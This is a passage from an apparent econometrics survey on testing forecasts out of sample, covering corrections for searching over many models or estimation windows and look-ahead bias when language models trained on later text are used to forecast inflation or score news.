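If the two statistics always move together, the second model gives chance no extra opportunity and the usual cut-offs apply.

Hubrich and West simulated an autoregressive series with two or four larger models, rolling windows of 40 to 400 observations, and 40 to 200 forecasts. They compared their test with three others. Two are chi-squared tests that combine all the models' MSPE differences, one with the Clark-West adjustment and one without. The third is Halbert White's 2000 reality check, a bootstrap test of whether the best of many models beats a benchmark. The sizes below are for tests at the 10 percent level across all 24 settings, and the power figures are for four larger models with a window of 100 observations and 100 forecasts.

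| Test | Median size | Range of sizes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Clark-West statistic | 7.1% | 4.3–10.0% | 83% |
| Chi-squared, adjusted | 12.0% | 9.1–18.5% | 78% |
| Chi-squared, unadjusted | 16.0% | 11.6–50.5% | 30% |
| White's reality check | 2.2% | 0–7.2% | 43% |

White's test has low power here because it uses unadjusted MSPEs and resamples the forecast errors without re-estimating the models. It therefore has the same bias against larger models as the Diebold-Mariano test. In the chi-squared tests, large negative differences count as evidence against the null, which is why the unadjusted version rejects so often when the larger models forecast worse only because of estimation noise.

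Hubrich and West then forecast US consumer price inflation one month ahead. Each of their four larger models added the inflation rate of one component (food, energy, other commodities or services) to an autoregression. For 1984–2004, the model with food prices had a Clark-West statistic of 1.86, which would have been significant at the 5 percent level if it had been the only model tested. The 10 percent cut-off for the best of four models was 1.92, so the joint test did not reject the null hypothesis. For 1970–1983, the services model had a statistic of 2.31, which was significant in both the single-model and joint tests.

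A second set of models used output growth and the change in unemployment in place of food and energy. The statistic for unemployment was 1.87 in the later period, below the cut-off of 1.93. The two sets together contain six different predictors, so a strict correction would use the largest of six statistics. If the statistics were independent, this would raise the 10 percent cut-off to about 2.11, which would not change any of these conclusions.

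Clark and McCracken's bootstrap reality check, from *Reality Checks and Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (2006), repeats the model search on artificial samples. The researcher keeps the predictors at their historical values, generates outcomes for which the benchmark is the true model, then re-estimates every model on each sample and records the largest statistic. The critical value then reflects the estimation noise and the correlation between the models. Hubrich and West report that bootstraps with re-estimation have worked well in simulations, and that Clark and McCracken also found White's version undersized. With 20 models, 300 forecast dates and 999 artificial samples, the method requires fitting models about six million times, which is manageable for least squares but not for most neural networks.

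### Testing hundreds of candidates

Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2023), in *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates*, average the statistics instead of taking the largest. Their benchmark is a constant mean, and each larger model adds a single predictor. To keep the variance from vanishing, they split the evaluation period into two unequal parts, such as the first 45 percent and the remaining 55 percent, and compare

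$$\tfrac12\left(\text{MSPE}_{1,\text{first}}+\text{MSPE}_{1,\text{second}}\right)-\text{MSPE}_{2} .$$

The larger model's MSPE covers the whole period, but the benchmark's figure gives the two parts of that period equal weight despite their different lengths. The two figures can therefore differ even when the models' errors are the same.

If every predictor is useless, all the larger models' errors approach the benchmark's as the sample grows. The individual statistics then approach the same value, and their average has the same standard normal distribution as each one. The same cut-off therefore works for ten candidates or 500. As in Pitarakis's earlier tests, the Clark-West adjustment increases power without changing this distribution in large samples.

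In simulations with 375 forecasts, the adjusted test had a size between 9.3 and 12.2 percent at the 10 percent level, whether there were 10, 50 or 500 candidate predictors. Power depended on how strong the useful predictors were. With two weak, slow-moving useful predictors among 100 candidates and the 45–55 split, power ranged from 35 to 75 percent.

Averaging works best when the useful predictor is correlated with many of the other candidates, because those candidates then also improve the forecast a little. With 100 candidates, a useful predictor unrelated to the other 99 shifts the average by only a hundredth as much as it shifts its own statistic. After a rejection, Gonzalo and Pitarakis pick the predictor with the largest individual statistic. In one design with two useful predictors among 100, this method picked one of the two about 60 percent of the time with 100 observations and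 94 percent with 200.

Changes in volatility can distort the results of this test and of Pitarakis's earlier ones. When all the predictors are useless, the expression above is approximately 0.05 times the difference between the benchmark's MSPE in the first part and in the second. Suppose the errors are normal and their variance falls from 1.5 to 1 at the split. With 375 forecasts, the statistic would typically be about 2.7, enough to reject at the 1 percent level. Gonzalo and Pitarakis forecast US industrial production from 130 series with data for 1960–2014. They strongly reject the null and pick out manufacturers' new orders. Their early forecasts include the volatile years before the mid-1980s, which may have contributed to the rejection.

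### Searching over estimation windows

Researchers also choose the length of the estimation window. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list earlier studies with windows from 42 to 216 observations. Most of these studies report results for only one length, so a reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried others first.

Inoue and Rossi calculate a test statistic for every window size between 15 and 85 percent of the sample, then take either the largest value or the average. For nested models they use an encompassing statistic from Clark and McCracken. Its numerator is proportional to the average adjusted difference, and its denominator is the larger model's MSPE instead of a standard error. They simulate critical values that account for the whole range of window sizes.

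The table gives rejection rates at the 5 percent level with 200 observations. In the last column, the predictor works only for the first 80 observations.

| Procedure | Useless predictor | Weak, constant effect | Strong effect that ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window of 40 | 5.8% | 25% | 90% |
| One window of 120 | 5.5% | 30% | 21% |
| Best of five windows, usual cut-offs | 14.4% | 47% | 96% |
| Best of all windows, usual cut-offs | 19.9% | 56% | 98% |
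| Largest statistic, corrected | 6.3% | 26% | 94% |
| Average statistic, corrected | 5.4% | 32% | 65% |

Trying every window and reporting the best result raises the false rejection rate to about 20 percent. This is far lower than the rate from trying 20 independent features, because neighbouring windows produce similar forecasts. In very large samples, the rate is still 10 to 13 percent for one to four added predictors.

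Conversely, the last column shows that a researcher who picks a single window may miss a real effect. A window of 40 leaves 40 forecasts from the period when the predictor worked, while a window of 120 leaves none. The corrected test based on the largest statistic finds the effect slightly more often than the better of the two single windows in the table, and the researcher doesn't need to know when the relationship ended.

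For exchange rates, the correction strengthened the evidence. Inoue and Rossi compared an interest-rate model with a random walk for eight countries. With a window of 120 months, the model was significantly better for two. The largest statistic across window lengths was significant for six, mostly because of results at short windows, but the average statistic was significant only for Canada. Inoue and Rossi think that short windows work better when relationships are unstable, but a forecaster would still have had to choose the right window in advance.

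All these corrections require a complete list of what the researcher tried. They cannot account for predictors that the researcher dropped without recording, or that earlier researchers tested on the same stock returns. New data are a better safeguard if the researcher settles on the model before seeing them. However, a language model may already have been trained on data that are new to the researcher.

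### When a language model may know the outcome

A language model whose training text runs up to 2024 was probably trained on many accounts of the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022. If a researcher asks it whether an article from early 2021 points to higher inflation, its answer may reflect what happened later. An index built from such answers contains look-ahead, even if the researcher dates every article correctly and estimates the regression only on past data. Kwon and colleagues' news index has this risk because they used language models to classify articles going back to 2000.

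The Clark-West adjustment cannot remove look-ahead. Suppose the benchmark's errors have a variance of 1, and the language model's score moves each forecast by a tenth of the benchmark's coming error, plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The adjusted difference in squared errors averages 0.2. With 100 forecasts and normal errors, the Clark-West statistic is typically about 3, and the out-of-sample R-squared is 10 percent. The adjustment subtracts the noise from estimating useless coefficients, but here the forecasts contain real information about the outcomes that a forecaster at the time could not have had.

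Time-shifted placebos, which Ning and Zhu used to check text features, do not solve this problem either. A language model's knowledge of April 2021 can help it forecast prices from articles published that month, but it helps much less if the researcher pairs those articles with prices from another month. The real text would therefore beat the placebo, and the look-ahead would seem to be genuine predictive content.

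### Inflation forecasts in simulated and real time

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, an early study of language models as forecasters, Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024) used Google's PaLM model to forecast inflation for 2019–2023. Its forecasts had lower mean squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. They called these forecasts in-sample because the model's training data could include the outcomes.

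Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, tested whether such results hold up in real time. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve, before anyone knew the outcomes. They also asked the same model to pretend it was each date in turn from January 2019 to April 2024 and to use no later information. They submitted these requests in October 2025, when all the outcomes were known.

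The table compares the forecasts for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Alam and colleagues treat April 2023 as the end of the model's training data. The last column shows how often each forecaster got the direction of change wrong.

| Period | Setting | ChatGPT's MSE | Cleveland Fed's MSE | Ratio | Wrong direction (ChatGPT / Cleveland Fed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
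| Jan 2019–Apr 2023 | Simulated, before the cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% / 18% |
| May 2023–Apr 2024 | Simulated, after the cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% / 8% |
| May 2024–Jun 2025 | Real time | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% / 15% |

The paper's abstract calls the simulated forecasts "comparable to existing benchmarks", but even before the cutoff their mean squared error was more than twice the Cleveland Fed's. In real time it was seven times the Cleveland Fed's. ChatGPT's error was smallest in real time, but inflation was also much steadier then, so the ratio of the two errors is the fairer measure.

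The longer forecasts also responded little to changes in inflation between forecasts. The twelve-month paths made in real time started at about the same level and ran nearly parallel.

One simulated forecast points directly to look-ahead. When Alam and colleagues set the date to May 2021 and asked the model for inflation in May 2022, it gave 8.6 percent on 17.5 percent of the days. Inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years. The actual figure was 8.53 percent.

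The model's forecasts may have deteriorated after the cutoff partly because it lacked current information, not only because it no longer knew the outcomes. It had no internet access and the prompt contained no recent data, while the Cleveland Fed's forecasts used current information. Even a forecaster who had never seen the outcomes would have fallen behind after ceasing to follow the news in April 2023. Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results to the prompt, which made the forecasts move more but did not necessarily make them more accurate. The real-time comparison covers only 14 months and one model from 2023, so it is better evidence about simulated evaluations than about how well current models forecast.

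### Testing for recall

Telling a model to ignore later information is not enough. Some researchers check whether the instruction works by asking the model about a major event that happened after the supposed date, such as an election. Alam and colleagues point out that a model may recognize and exclude a famous event more easily than an ordinary economic figure. They cite *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) for cases of perfect recall of past data.

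*Fake Date Tests* (2026) proposes checks that use the forecasts themselves. In the first, the researcher gives the model a set of economic statistics and tells it not to use any other information from after a date well in the past. The researcher then repeats the request with the same statistics but a false forecast date. If the model follows the instruction, the forecast should not change. If figures from early 2021 lead to a forecast of 8 percent under their true date and 3 percent under a false one, the model is probably using information about 2021 from its training data.

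The second test moves the information cutoff up to the date of the first forecast to check for a subtler bias that comes from background knowledge of the period. A model has less of this knowledge about the present the longer ago it was released, so evaluating it on well-documented years can overstate how well it will perform in use. The second test is informative only if the model passes the first. None of the models in the study passed either test, even with a fairly strict prompt.

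*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures recall separately for each company and date. The researcher withholds the news and prompts the model to recall what it can about the company's share price on the next trading day. The model should answer confidently if it has memorized later coverage and decline otherwise. If the forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger, look-ahead is a likely explanation.

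### Training models only on earlier text

A more thorough solution is to use a model that could have existed at the forecast date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) presents two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each new version is the previous year's model trained further on the new year's text. A researcher can score an article from 2010 with the 2009 version, which was trained only on text from 2009 or earlier.

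*SciTBERT* (2026), a similar series for scientific and technical text, trains each yearly model from scratch with its own tokenizer, the component that divides text into words and word fragments. A tokenizer built on later text could leak information by treating a new technical term as a common word before anyone had used it.

These models are only as reliable as the dates on their training text. A web page from 2005 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2012. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests its models by asking them to name US presidents, including ones elected after the cutoff, but acknowledges that some of the text may be misdated. This check can detect a large leak more easily than a few misdated articles about one company.

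*DatedGPT* (2026) measures how much look-ahead matters. It trains twelve models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) each, and uses them to predict stock returns from 61,000 sets of daily company headlines. The headlines had predictive content even without look-ahead, as the trading strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.20. Models whose training text covered the outcomes added a premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation, significant at the 1 percent level.

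The models have only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. If a small model's index fails the Clark-West test, the text may be uninformative or the model may have interpreted it poorly.

Changing models every year can also make the scores inconsistent, because the 2009 and 2010 versions may score the same article differently. Rescoring the whole archive with the latest permitted version would fix this, but that version's training data may include the outcomes in the estimation period. The forecasts would still use no information from after the forecast date, but the estimated coefficient could be too large. Scoring each article with the model of its own time avoids this problem but makes the index less consistent.

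### Evaluating after the training cutoff

Researchers who want to use a leading model can evaluate it only on outcomes after its training cutoff, as Ning and Zhu did for Australian electricity prices. This removes look-ahead from the evaluation if the cutoff is correct. OpenAI's documents gave both April and December 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4 Turbo, and Alam and colleagues warn that providers may update models in stages. Starting the evaluation several months after the latest stated cutoff reduces the risk of look-ahead.

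The main cost is a short sample. If a predictor's contribution is stable, its average Clark-West statistic grows with the square root of the number of forecasts. Suppose the statistic would average 2.5 over 20 years of monthly forecasts. The normal approximation gives these chances of rejecting at the 10 percent level:

| Monthly forecasts | Average statistic | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
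| 240 | 2.50 | 89% |
| 60 | 1.25 | 49% |
| 24 | 0.79 | 31% |
| 12 | 0.56 | 24% |

A year after the cutoff, the test would miss this predictor about three times in four. Searching over several models makes short samples even less informative. In Hubrich and West's simulations with four larger models and a window of 100, the power of their test fell from 96 percent with 200 forecasts to 50 percent with 40. The predictors in those simulations were strong, so power would be lower with weak ones.

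Daily data provide more forecasts, but two months of them may contain only one or two important events. Forecasting many companies at once also adds less information than the same number of independent forecasts would, because the same news can move all their share prices on the same day.

Look-ahead can also affect the evaluation through the coefficients. Suppose a news index has a variance of 1 and the benchmark forecasts zero. In the estimation period, the language model's training data partly revealed the outcomes, and the coefficient on the index was estimated at 1. After the cutoff, the true coefficient is 0.3. The average adjusted difference is then +0.6, but the raw difference in MSPE is −0.4. A significant Clark-West statistic would correctly indicate that the index contains information, although the forecasts are more than three times too large. Re-estimating the coefficient on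 post-cutoff data would fix this, but would leave even fewer observations for the evaluation.

Waiting does not solve the problem if the researcher keeps switching to newer models, because each one has a later cutoff and the evaluation has to start again. Saving the forecasts as the model makes them, as Alam and colleagues did with their hourly requests, helps because the recorded forecasts stay the same even if later models are trained on the outcomes.
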